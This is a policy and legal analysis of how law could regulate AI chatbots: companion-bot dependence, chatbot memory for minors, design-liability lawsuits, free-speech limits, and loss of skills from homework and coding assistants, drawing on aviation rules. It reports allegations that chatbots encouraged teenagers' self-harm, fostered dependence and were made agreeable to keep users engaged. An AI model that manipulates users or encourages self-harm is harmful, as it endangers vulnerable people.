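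In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene when someone showed extreme emotion or addiction. After two hours of continuous use, a message would remind the user to stop. The draft would also bar providers from designing services with the goal of making users dependent or replacing their social contact.

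The duty to detect dependence might lead a company to find the few users who are in serious trouble. But the company would have to analyse people's most private conversations continuously, and decide how much attachment is too much without any agreed threshold. It would miss some users who need help and intervene with others who don't, such as an adult who enjoys a harmless nightly chat with an AI friend.

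### The memory dilemma

These texts ban listed features, ban a likely effect, or require an assessment. A chatbot's memory is a good test of all three methods because it can both help and harm the same child. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot that she has been thinking about suicide, and the next evening writes only that she is tired. A chatbot that remembers the first conversation could recognise a warning, while one that has forgotten it might suggest an early night. But the same memory also lets the chatbot ask about her friends by name and mention her favourite song, which makes her feel that it knows her.

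A ban on a listed feature is the easiest requirement to enforce. New York's January bill classed a chatbot feature as unsafe if it used a minor's health details or personal matters from more than twelve hours earlier, or from any previous session. An inspector could mention a dead grandmother on Monday and check whether the chatbot brought her up on Tuesday, without having to prove that anyone had become attached. But the bill had no exception for safety, so on its face the chatbot could not have used the girl's warning the next evening. The passed bill also restricts some uses of personal information, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026).

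A ban based on likely effect avoids that mistake. A company could keep memory that protects children and drop the uses that make them dependent. The ban would also cover tactics that lawmakers had not foreseen. But the regulator would have to show that memory makes dependence likely, and the available trials provide little evidence on that question. Kirk and colleagues varied how eagerly a chatbot sought a relationship, not how much it remembered. A company could attribute a child's dependence to the chatbot's friendliness, or to the loneliness that brought the child to the app.

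An assessment requires the company, which has the data, to investigate the risk. The company could turn memory off for a random half of its teenage users, with suitable safeguards, and compare how they cope when they stop using the chatbot. It could also count how often remembering an earlier conversation helped the system to recognise a crisis. Only an assessment would produce the missing evidence, but it also gives the girl the least protection in the meantime, because a company can assess a risk, call it moderate and change very little.

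The KIDS Act proposal combines all three methods. Besides the ban on relationships likely to create dependence and the duty to assess, it would stop chatbots from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where necessary for safety. This combination is the best available solution, because a regulator could enforce the memory limit now while companies gather evidence on the rest. The words "by default" suggest that someone could switch memory on, for instance for a tutor.

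The safety exception will need careful wording, because a company has to store a disclosure to use it for safety, and a caring follow-up question the next day may both protect a girl and deepen her attachment to the chatbot. One solution is to keep a separate record of danger signs that the crisis system can access but the ordinary conversation can't. An inspector could test this with two accounts, mentioning suicidal thoughts in one and a new puppy in the other. The next day, the chatbot should respond to the danger in the first account and show no memory of the puppy in the second.

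New York's January bill would also have made it easier to prove in court that a chatbot harmed a user. It would have let injured people sue, and if a user had harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged them to, the court would have presumed that the chatbot caused or contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. Such a presumption is reasonable when the company holds the transcripts and the event is clear. A presumption for dependence that develops gradually would be much harder to write, because there is no single event to trigger it.

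### What the texts omit about learning

The French parents in the survey Galissaire reports were particularly worried about their children's ability to think independently, but lawmakers have not taken up that concern. Washington's Senate text and New York's bill as introduced don't mention learning, skill or critical thinking. The duties that Roeingh and Galissaire describe in Article 14 don't either, and neither do those reported for New York's signed law. When these texts refer to dependence or reliance, they mean emotional dependence.

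Both measures also exempt some tools used for work. New York's January bill left out systems that employers use for "employee productivity". Washington's text excludes bots used only for purposes such as productivity or technical assistance, unless they both sustain a relationship and are likely to elicit emotional responses. Malouf's coding agent would be exempt under both. These exemptions are reasonable in a law about companionship, but they leave out the workplaces where a professional is most likely to lose a skill.

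Some of the rules could still change how a homework chatbot behaves, though they would not stop it from giving pupils the full solution to every problem. In New York, a tutoring chatbot that counts as a companion may have to stop praising pupils so warmly or presenting itself as their teacher. Under the KIDS Act, it would start each session without a record of what the pupil struggled with last week, unless someone could switch its memory on.

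## Have courts accepted legal duties over product design?

American courts have begun to accept that a company can be liable for how it designs an online product. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for features that kept a child on their apps, and in June the judge upheld the verdict. Both companies have appealed. Similar claims against chatbot makers have settled or are still in progress. These cases rest mainly on deaths, violence and mental illness, so they offer little help to someone who has only become worse at algebra or coding.

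### What a claimant has to prove

Someone harmed by a product can argue that its design was defective. A court may ask whether the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or whether its dangers outweigh its benefits when the company could have chosen a safer design. A failure-to-warn claim covers dangers that the company knew or should have known about and that users would not recognise. To prove negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care, the claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused them an injury.

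Bastani and colleagues' experiment would help a pupil with parts of such a case, because their guarded tutor shows that a safer design was possible and pupils using the plain chatbot did not notice the danger. But the pupil would still have to prove an injury and its cause, which are the harder parts.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. According to Whitford, she argued that these features addicted her to the apps, which then worsened her depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia.

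Her lawyers focused on design because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, generally protects online companies from liability for what their users post. The court instructed the jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos she saw.

The two sides disagreed most about causation. Meta pointed to the plaintiff's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube produced data showing that she had watched Shorts, its endlessly scrolling feed, for about a minute a day on average. But she had to prove only that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not the sole cause. After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found for her by ten votes to two on every question, according to Good Morning America. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive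 damages, with Meta to pay 70%.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. She found substantial evidence that Meta's features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* disputes this separation of features from content by imagining an Instagram with the same infinite scroll where every video shows paint drying. Nobody would become addicted to that app, but this doesn't show that the scroll is harmless when the videos are good, because a child might have stopped after one if the next had not started by itself.

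Meta and YouTube appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, lists arguments they could make, including that product liability law developed for physical products and physical injuries. If an appeals court accepts that argument in a case about depression, a claim over lost skills would have almost no chance.

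Kaley's case was a bellwether, or test case, for thousands of others, but most later test cases have settled. Meta, TikTok and YouTube settled with two teenagers, and Snap followed in November, in the week set for opening statements. The law professor Gregory Dickinson says the companies have decent defences on causation but fear how juries will receive them (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). Settlements create no precedent, so the law on addictive design still depends heavily on one trial.

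### Lawsuits over chatbots

The first prominent chatbot case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, also ended without a trial. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, along with Google, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge accepted that the app could count as a product where a claim concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The companies settled in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the design had caused the boy's death. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) reports the settlement and earlier, similar suits against the same companies in New York, Texas and Colorado.

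In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine blame ChatGPT for his suicide. They allege that OpenAI designed it to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and points to warning signs from before he used it. Meta tried much the same defence against Kaley.

OpenAI has a different defence in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would not work well in a case about homework, because a company can easily foresee that pupils will copy answers.

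Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Unusually, the state's *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) includes lost abilities among the harms. The state alleges that users "have lost critical thinking skills" and that reliance on ChatGPT may contribute to "cognitive atrophy".

The state's evidence for this is weak. The state relies heavily on the MIT essay study, whose brain recordings do not establish lasting damage. It also cites research by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft as finding that excessive AI use weakens judgement, but that research surveyed workers about their own impressions. The passage does not mention the Turkish school experiment, which is much better evidence. The state's examples of OpenAI's unfair practices include features that promote compulsive use and failing to warn of ChatGPT's dangers, but not lost skills. A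 court could therefore decide the case without ruling on cognitive decline.

On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse it of making ChatGPT agreeable and seemingly compassionate so that people trust it and use it for longer. They also say ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and has encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

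OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It added that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). These figures are a reasonable response to a charge of compulsive use, but not to a charge that ChatGPT reduces learning.

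The eight states are suing under consumer protection laws, which have an important advantage over a private claim. When New Mexico sued Meta under its own consumer protection law, it did not have to show that Meta's design had harmed any particular child (Batt, 2026, *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*). In March 2026, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety.

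### Does regulating design restrict speech?

Companies also argue that design rules restrict speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. If a rule singles out speech for its content, a court normally applies strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Most rules fail this test. If a rule burdens speech regardless of its content, the court usually applies intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a rule that does not burden much more speech than necessary. A rule that does not affect expression only has to be rational.

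NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, has challenged two California laws on these grounds. The first was the state's design code for children. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, kept the code's impact assessments blocked because they required companies to judge which content might harm children and to reduce children's exposure to it. It sent the rest back to the lower court for closer analysis. In March 2025 the lower court blocked the whole code again, and California appealed.

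California's law on addictive feeds bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent consents. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to block that rule because the trade group NetChoice had not shown that such feeds generally express a message of the platform's own. The court blocked a separate requirement to hide the number of "likes" from minors by default, which it treated as a rule about content. Individual companies can still argue that their own feeds are expressive.

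These rulings suggest that courts are more likely to uphold a state law if it regulates what a product does and doesn't ask companies to judge content. Requiring companies to assess whether pupils can still solve equations alone should therefore be legally safer than requiring them to assess harmful material.

With chatbots, courts must first decide whether the output is speech. The judge in Garcia's case was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that Character.AI's output was speech. Batt, whose organisation represented Garcia, goes further and writes that the judge said it was not. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review her decision. Batt adds that chatbot companies also have a weaker claim to Section 230, since they generate text themselves instead of hosting other people's. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* warns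 that the "design" label, when applied to decisions about how to present speech, could become a broad way around the First Amendment, including for generative AI.

A rule requiring homework products to give hints before answers would raise a free-speech problem because it changes the words the pupil reads. A company could argue that the rule bans true statements, such as the answer to an algebra problem. The state could reply that the rule covers every subject, favors no viewpoint and leaves the answer available if a teacher or parent changes the setting. A court might well apply intermediate scrutiny on that basis, but nobody can be sure.

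Good experiments would help the state under either test. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the supporting studies showed correlation, not causation. A state defending a hint rule could cite Bastani and colleagues' randomized experiment.

### Is becoming less able an injury?

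In negligence cases, courts readily recognise physical injuries such as a broken leg and, within limits, psychiatric illness. They are much less willing to recognise purely financial losses. If Malouf missed out on a job after failing a coding test, a US court would probably treat the lost salary as a purely financial loss.

American courts have also rejected claims from people who say they never learned. In Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District (1976), a young man sued his former schools because he had graduated reading at only about the level of a 10-year-old. A California appeals court found no injury that negligence law recognised, and thought that too many influences outside school affect whether a child learns to read. It was also concerned about the burden such claims would place on public schools. That burden is a poor reason to protect a software company, but the court's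 other reasons apply almost unchanged to a homework chatbot.

English law is more open to the idea. In Phelps v Hillingdon (2000), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed a claim by a woman after a school psychologist failed to identify her dyslexia. The judges accepted that poorer educational attainment, and the lower earnings that followed, could count as damage. But the psychologist had assessed her individually, which made it easier to find a duty of care. A company that sells an AI tutor designed to adapt to each pupil is in a somewhat similar position, more so than the maker of a general chatbot.

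For adults, the closest English case may be Dryden v Johnson Matthey (2018), about factory workers who had become sensitive to platinum salts. They had no symptoms but could no longer work safely around the salts. The UK Supreme Court held that this was an injury because a change in their bodies had reduced their capacity for work. Malouf's capacity for work has fallen too, but a judge would probably say that everybody forgets what they do not practise. Florida's lawyers may have had this objection in mind when they described the harm from relying on ChatGPT as "physiological".

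### Proving the cause for one person

Even if a court accepted lost ability as an injury, experiments on groups would not settle an individual's case. In Liu and colleagues' larger fractions experiment, people who had used the assistant got 29% of the final problems wrong, compared with 23% for the control group. The assistant therefore accounts for about a fifth of the wrong answers among people who had used it. If one of them sued over a particular wrong answer, they would probably have got it wrong anyway, and civil courts generally decide on what is more likely than not. The "substantial factor" test allows for several causes, but it usually does not help a claimant who would have suffered the same harm without the defendant.

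The Pennsylvania pupil would face this problem if he claimed that a chatbot made him fail his algebra final. He could claim instead that it lowered his score by a few marks, which would be easier to prove but would hardly justify a lawsuit.

His best evidence would be his own records, including the tool's logs, which should show which topics he copied and which he worked through himself. If he failed the questions on the copied topics and passed the others, the copying would look like the cause. The company would reply that he copied the topics he already found hardest, so he would need earlier test scores to show he had started out equally good at both. Malouf could compare old code with new code written without AI, but would then have to separate the effect of the coding agent's design from the effect of the employer's decision to use it. In both cases, a court might reduce any damages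 because the user chose to delegate the work.

A state suing under consumer protection law could avoid most of these questions. Suppose a company advertised a homework app as helping children learn, although its own tests showed that children did worse once the app was taken away. The state could sue over the advertisement without proving that any particular pupil would have passed if they had never used the app.

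## Could these duties be extended to the loss of skills?

Lawmakers could write a workable duty for homework chatbots now, because a randomized experiment supports a specific design and an inspector can check whether a product follows it. They would struggle to write one for makers of coding assistants. To protect junior programmers' skills, they would do better to regulate the programmers' employers. Aviation regulators already take this approach with airlines when pilots lose practice at flying by hand.

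### What a duty has to specify

A regulator can enforce a duty only if the text of the duty specifies which ability it protects, who owes it, what harm they should foresee, what part of the design they can change, how they show that they have complied, and who checks. The answers differ a lot between a 15-year-old who does algebra homework with a chatbot sold for schoolwork and a programmer in her first job who uses a coding assistant that her employer pays for.

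| | Homework chatbot | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Protected ability | Solving set problems alone | Finding and fixing errors in code alone |
| Duty holder | Developer | Developer or employer |
| Foreseeable harm | He never learns the method | She never learns to debug, so she cannot check the AI's code |
| Design lever | Starting with a hint or with a full solution | Explaining an error or just fixing it |
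| Standard of compliance | Pupils do as well without AI as those who practised from a textbook | No agreed standard |
| Enforcer | Consumer or online safety regulator, advised by exam specialists | Workplace or industry regulator |

Defining the protected ability is the hardest part of drafting such a duty. "Critical thinking" is too vague to test, but a law can't list every topic in algebra. The best compromise is to protect whatever a course already assesses, since its curriculum lists the skills and its exam measures them. This doesn't help the programmer, who has no curriculum. As coding agents improve, her employer may also need people who can judge code more than people who can write it, and a law that named a skill could go on protecting it after everyone had stopped using it.

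### Four duties for the homework chatbot

Under a design code, a product sold for schoolwork would have to respond to a set problem with a hint and explain any step on request. It would show the full solution only after the pupil had tried the problem, or if a teacher or parent had changed the setting. In Liu and colleagues' fractions experiments, the people who worked alone saw the correct solution after each mistake and still did better later, so letting pupils check their work is probably safe. The product would also have to recognise when a pupil had typed nonsense as an attempt. The larger weakness is the code's limited scope. The pupil could still switch to a general chatbot, and a code based on data protection law might not cover the answers at all.

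A duty of care would require the developer to take reasonable steps to ensure that pupils who practise with its product do at least as well without it as pupils who practise from a textbook. Of the two products in Bastani and colleagues' experiment, the plain chatbot would have failed this standard and the guarded tutor would roughly have met it. The duty would also cover products that lawmakers had not foreseen, such as an agent that completes exercises on a school's website. However, a developer could add a study mode, watch pupils ignore it and argue that it had taken reasonable steps.

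A risk-assessment duty would require the developer to test how well a sample of pupils perform without the product, every year and before any major change. The developer would also have to publish the results, reduce any loss of skill it found, and pay an independent auditor to check the test. This would produce evidence that is now scarce. But if the developer chose the problems, the comparison group and the delay before the test, it could easily design a test that missed the loss. The regulator should therefore set the test, which would also give the auditor a definite standard to check against. The duty would need a much lower size threshold than the Digital Services Act's, which even a popular homework app might not reach.

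A feature ban would stop the product from giving anyone under 18 the full solution to a homework problem. But the product often couldn't tell a homework problem from a textbook example that a pupil wanted explained, and a developer could get round the ban by having the product solve the same equation with one number changed. The hint default is a better rule, and the comparison with textbooks would show whether it was working.

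### Four duties for the coding assistant

A design code might require the assistant to explain an error before fixing it whenever the user is new to programming. The product would need a way to identify these users, and nobody has shown that this design helps. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who asked for explanations did better on the quiz, but they had chosen to ask, so the explanations may not have caused the difference. A milder rule could require developers to offer a learning mode that employers can switch on for selected staff. Any large developer could comply, but employers might leave the mode off, as most instructors did in the Maryland trial.

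A duty of care would require the developer to take reasonable steps to ensure that its assistant doesn't prevent new programmers from learning to debug. The developer could fairly reply that it doesn't choose a programmer's tasks, set her deadlines or decide whether a senior colleague reviews her work. It could report to her employer how much debugging she hands over to the assistant, but few junior staff would want a regulator to require that.

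A risk assessment is more promising. The developer would test whether programmers learn an unfamiliar tool less well with the assistant, and give the results to its customers. Shen and Tamkin's experiment was small and short enough that a large company could afford to repeat it for each major version. The results would not show the developer what to change, but they would help an employer decide when junior staff should work unaided.

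Regulators could not defend a rule that stops an AI product from fixing an error until the programmer has tried to fix it herself. If a payment system fails at night, the company needs it fixed at once, and the rule would also slow down engineers with twenty years' experience.

### Where the comparison with addictive design fails

The proposals on addictive design might seem an obvious model for duties covering the loss of skills. Infinite scroll and instant answers are both defaults that most users don't change, and both cause harm that builds up over many uses, each trivial on its own. Companies' commercial incentives are also similar. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that companies have no clear economic reason to build assistants that demand more of their users, and that encouraging people to take breaks directly reduces traffic.

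A regulator can say that autoplay weakens a TikTok viewer's control, because the viewer didn't ask for the next video. It can't easily say that about a chatbot that gave a pupil the answer they asked for. Saving effort is also the benefit that people pay for. TikTok would still have its videos without infinite scroll, but few people would buy a coding assistant that saved no effort. And a general chatbot serves both pupils who need to learn to solve an equation and engineers who only need it solved.

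Time spent, the usual measure of addictive design, can also mislead regulators. A tutor that gives hints keeps a pupil working for longer than a chatbot he can copy from, so a regulator that counted minutes would judge the tutor more harmful. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose enforced time limits for heavy users, which may suit emotional dependence but would do little about copied homework. Lawmakers should write a separate duty for lost skills instead of stretching the definition of addictive design to include them.

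### What regulators ask of airlines

Aviation is the strongest precedent because its regulators act on skills that experienced adults may lose through automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that automation is in use for 90% of flight time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. The audit cites a 2010 study in which pilots' average scores for manual flying ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the FAA's standard of 4. The study attributed the low scores partly to a decline in manual skills.

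In January 2013 the FAA warned airlines that continuous use of automatic systems could leave pilots less able to recover an aircraft quickly. That July, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed short of the runway at San Francisco. Investigators found that the crew did not properly understand the automation and let the aircraft become too slow.

The binding US requirement dates from that November, when the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) added more manual flying to airline training. Airlines had until 2019 to comply. *Pilots*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires each airline to train its pilots in an advanced simulator to fly slowly by hand, cope with unreliable airspeed readings, and fly departures and arrivals manually. Pilots must repeat this training, along with recovery from stalls and other upsets, every 24 months.

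US and European regulators only make recommendations about manual flying on everyday flights. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines to encourage it when conditions allow, sometimes for a whole flight. It warns them against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless "validated scientific evidence" supports the number. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) is more cautious about practice on passenger flights. It encourages airlines to identify suitable opportunities, but concludes that the problem does not justify a mandatory safety directive. So even in aviation, regulators require periodic training without having established how much practice maintains a skill.

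The FAA also advises airlines to test pilots with unexpected situations, because familiar exercises may not reveal their underlying skill. Tests of pupils would need unexpected problems too, or developers could train pupils to pass them. Aviation offers some evidence about mental skills as well. An advisory committee's recommendation, published by the FAA, cites a NASA study which concluded that skills such as navigation and recognising failures erode quickly without practice. This may apply to programming, because debugging is more like recognising a failure than steering an aircraft.

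These duties fall on the airline because it controls how much its pilots practice manual flying. The Inspector General notes that airlines decide how their pilots use automation in advanced flight procedures, and EASA found that airline policies range from requiring full automation outside take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible. Pilots of the same aircraft can therefore get very different amounts of practice at different airlines. Unlike the manufacturer, an airline also employs its pilots, runs their training and can send them to a simulator. Automation has made flying safer overall, so it would be absurd to make the autopilot worse to get pilots to fly manually more often.

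Manufacturers do have design duties, such as providing a quick way to disconnect the autopilot. But the FAA's guidance on maintaining manual flying skills says only that it "may also be helpful" to manufacturers. EASA's planned rules on AI may change this slightly. According to a presentation published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, EASA's guidance lists the "risk of de-skilling" among the ethical questions to assess for an AI system. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA's first proposal covers ethics and human factors, and that a second will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. If deskilling remains on the list, a company seeking approval for a cockpit AI may have to consider its effect on pilots' skills before any airline buys it.

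Putting the duty on airlines has not made it easy to enforce. The Inspector General found in 2016 that the FAA could not determine how often pilots flew manually. Two of the nine airlines that investigators visited discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, according to PBS's *Government not ensuring airline pilots' skills are sharp*.

An equivalent duty for software would apply to employers that rely on junior staff to check AI-written code. They would have to have those staff regularly find and fix errors without AI, and train any who can't. This would be excessive for a company that makes a photo-editing app but reasonable for one that writes software for hospitals or power stations, where a missed error can hurt people who had no say in how the programmers worked. Also, no regulator licenses programmers the way aviation authorities license pilots.

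During the school day, a pupil's school decides when he practises without help, much as an airline does for its pilots. At home, only his parents can do this, and they rarely see how he uses the chatbot. That is the best reason to make the chatbot's developer responsible for protecting his skills, even though aviation regulators do not give aircraft manufacturers the equivalent duty.

### Rules for schools and employers

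The EU's AI Act already places some duties on organisations that use AI, which it calls deployers. As enacted in 2024, the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them and stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on their output. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A regulator could argue that a doctor who can no longer spot a tumour unaided lacks the competence to oversee software that looks for tumours. But the Act does not require hospitals to keep checking doctors' competence, as US rules require airlines to do with pilots.

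In education, the high-risk category mainly covers systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning, place pupils at a level or detect cheating, so neither of the two products discussed here would normally qualify. But a tutor that a school uses to evaluate pupils and adjust their lessons could qualify, and so face stricter duties than a chatbot that only gives answers.

The Act also requires developers and deployers to give staff adequate AI literacy, meaning enough knowledge to use AI sensibly and understand its risks. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed easing this duty and delaying some of the rules on high-risk systems. Even if the literacy duty is not eased, it would do little to prevent the loss of skills. A training course could teach the junior programmer that she will learn less if the assistant does all her debugging, but it would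 not give her time to practise or change her deadlines.

Some school authorities have acted more directly. In September 2026, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* that New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, had that month announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, so it would not apply to most 15-year-olds, who are in high school. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

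A district can enforce such a ban on its own laptops, which would have removed the tool that the Pennsylvania pupil used every day. It cannot enforce the ban on phones at home, where pupils do most of their homework. A complete ban also rules out teacher-led lessons with AI, like those in Sierra Leone. Schools could instead protect unaided practice by setting aside supervised time for it and leaving teachers free to use AI in the rest of the lesson.

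### How specific the published proposals are

Several organisations have called for rules on AI's cognitive effects, but their proposals rarely specify a duty that a regulator could enforce. The World Economic Forum's *As AI becomes cognitive infrastructure, policy-makers must govern for resilience* (2026) calls for "cognitive-aware" design standards, which governments would encourage or require. CETEP's *Democracy in AI Mediated Environments* (2026) recommends widening the definition of systemic risk in EU law to cover harm to the information people receive, rather than to their skills. Lawmakers could use the same kind of amendment to add the loss of skills to the Digital Services Act's list of systemic risks.

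Chalkidis and Søgaard call for regulation but don't draft a duty or say who would enforce it. They are much more specific about design. They want assistants to give "critical AI feedback", which means asking the user questions instead of delivering a long answer at once. They wrote an instruction to this effect and tried it on DeepSeek V3.2, a freely available Chinese model. When someone wanted a recipe, the assistant asked questions about the request before settling on a dish. This approach may help a pupil learning algebra, but many people who just want a recipe would find it tiresome, so it would make a poor default. Chalkidis and Søgaard offer only a few simple examples and say that researchers still need to test the idea.

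The most developed legal proposal comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). In its series on AI, CFG proposes making "cognitive integrity" a shared standard for enforcing existing EU laws. It defines this as people's capacity to engage autonomously in processes such as attention, decision-making and critical thinking, and to act on their own goals "rather than being steered by external systems". This definition fits a companion chatbot that manipulates a lonely user better than it fits copied homework. A pupil who copies algebra answers from a chatbot wants to finish his homework, and the chatbot helps him do it. CFG also says that abilities weaken when people stop using them, which does apply to the pupil, but a regulator would need to know which part of the definition took priority.

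The third part of the series, the Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, cites Shen and Tamkin's experiment as evidence that AI can undermine learning when it replaces active problem-solving. It relies too heavily on the small MIT essay study, which it treats as showing that reduced brain engagement persisted after people stopped using AI. Its legal discussion mainly covers harmful content, recommender systems and deepfakes, and it does not propose a rule about how an assistant should help someone who is learning.

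The Centre for Future Generations' *Cognitive integrity* recommends safety evaluations of how AI systems affect human thinking and behaviour. These resemble the risk assessment drafted above, but the paper leaves the tests to future researchers, who would get access to companies' data. That data would be of limited use for measuring lost skills, because chatbot logs do not show what a pupil can do without the chatbot.

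Its most useful idea for lost skills is collective redress, which would let a group sue on evidence that a design feature harms users in general, even if no individual could prove what caused their own loss. Pupils who had used a product like the plain chatbot could rely on Bastani and colleagues' experiment. The court would have to decide how to divide compensation when some of those pupils had lost nothing. It could avoid that problem by ordering the developer to change the default instead, which would help future users but not the pupils already harmed.

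## Should the law protect adults who choose to rely on AI?

Most adults should stay free to let AI do work they could learn to do themselves. Lawmakers have good reason to step in when a company misleads users, when users cannot give up a product without distress, or when other people depend on users' skills. Lawmakers have much less reason to require companies to make assistants less convenient just to keep users in practice.

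### The case for leaving adults alone

Adults give up skills all the time. Someone who follows satellite navigation to work every day may never learn the roads, and many people who own a calculator would struggle with long division. They save time, and few of them wish the law had stopped them. Rao's *‘Deskilling’* quotes an argument from The Atlantic that because nobody likes to see hard-won abilities become obsolete, "we have to resist the tug of sentimentality". If Malouf would rather design software than write every line of it, a law that forced Malouf to keep practising would impose somebody else's idea of a good engineer.

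A regulator would also have to decide which of an adult's abilities to protect, with no curriculum as a guide. A list drawn up in 1970 might have included shorthand and the slide rule, which few people need today.

Rules that add friction, such as making users attempt a task before AI helps, would be hardest on some of the people who gain most from AI. A programmer with an injured hand may use a coding agent because typing hurts. A dyslexic office worker may need a chatbot to draft emails, and someone with a brain injury may need one to plan the day. Having to attempt these tasks first would bring back the effort that AI spares them, and such requirements have not reliably helped even students. An exemption for disabled people would help only those willing to tell a software company about their disability, and perhaps to prove it. In the United States, companies could also challenge the rule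 as a restriction on speech.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, opposes broad rules even for children. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* recommends better parental controls and safeguards against specific dangers, such as conversations about suicide, because a feature that harms one child may be valuable to another. ITIF thinks a duty of care is too vague and would lead to frivolous lawsuits. It also opposes government time limits, warning labels and talk of "addiction", and warns that checking everyone's age would burden adults.

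ITIF does not discuss adults who lose skills, and its argument applies only partly to them. Parents can watch how a chatbot affects their child and change the settings. An adult usually has nobody to do this and has to judge the product's effects while using it.

### When the choice is poorly informed or not free

A choice deserves less deference if the person making it cannot see how it harms them. Relying on AI hides the loss of skill because the assisted work looks good. Gutoreva and colleagues use the term "hollowed mind" for someone who still appears productive but has lost the independent judgement needed to govern their tools. Work Shift's *AI Can’t Augment What It Erodes* warns that companies pushing AI into every workflow may end up with staff who cannot perform without it.

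Neither source measured the problem. The best evidence that users misjudge the loss is that the pupils in Bastani and colleagues' study did not think they had learned less. Some adults do notice the loss, as the senior oncologist in Ehsan and colleagues' study did. So this argument supports telling adults what tests have found, but not overriding their choice once they know.

The loss of skill also comes later than the choice to rely on AI. A programmer who hands over one error at a time may end up unable to debug without ever having decided to give up the skill. Gutoreva and colleagues warn of a trap in which regaining independent judgement eventually takes too much effort. The strength of this argument depends on whether a few weeks' practice would restore her skill, which nobody has measured. If it would, she can change her mind, and the law has little reason to interfere.

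Some skills matter to people other than those who have them. Janet Rafner, a management researcher at Aarhus University, says in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM that unchecked deskilling can erode organisations' capacity as well as individuals' expertise. If nobody at a bank can reconcile the accounts without AI, the bank cannot check the AI's figures or cope with an outage, and its customers never agreed to that risk. A rule protecting them is not paternalistic. But this argument applies only to jobs where such harm is likely, and the duty to maintain skills should usually fall on the employer, as it does on airlines.

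Competition can leave people with no real choice about using AI. A programmer who takes three days to finish a task without an agent will soon look slow if her colleagues finish it in a day with one. In a survey by the consultancy BCG, 53% of business leaders cited slower development of junior staff, and one said that "Winning at speed eliminates good debate." These are executives' impressions, but the pressure they describe is plausible. Even if everyone on a team wanted a morning a week without AI, anyone who took it alone would fall behind the others.

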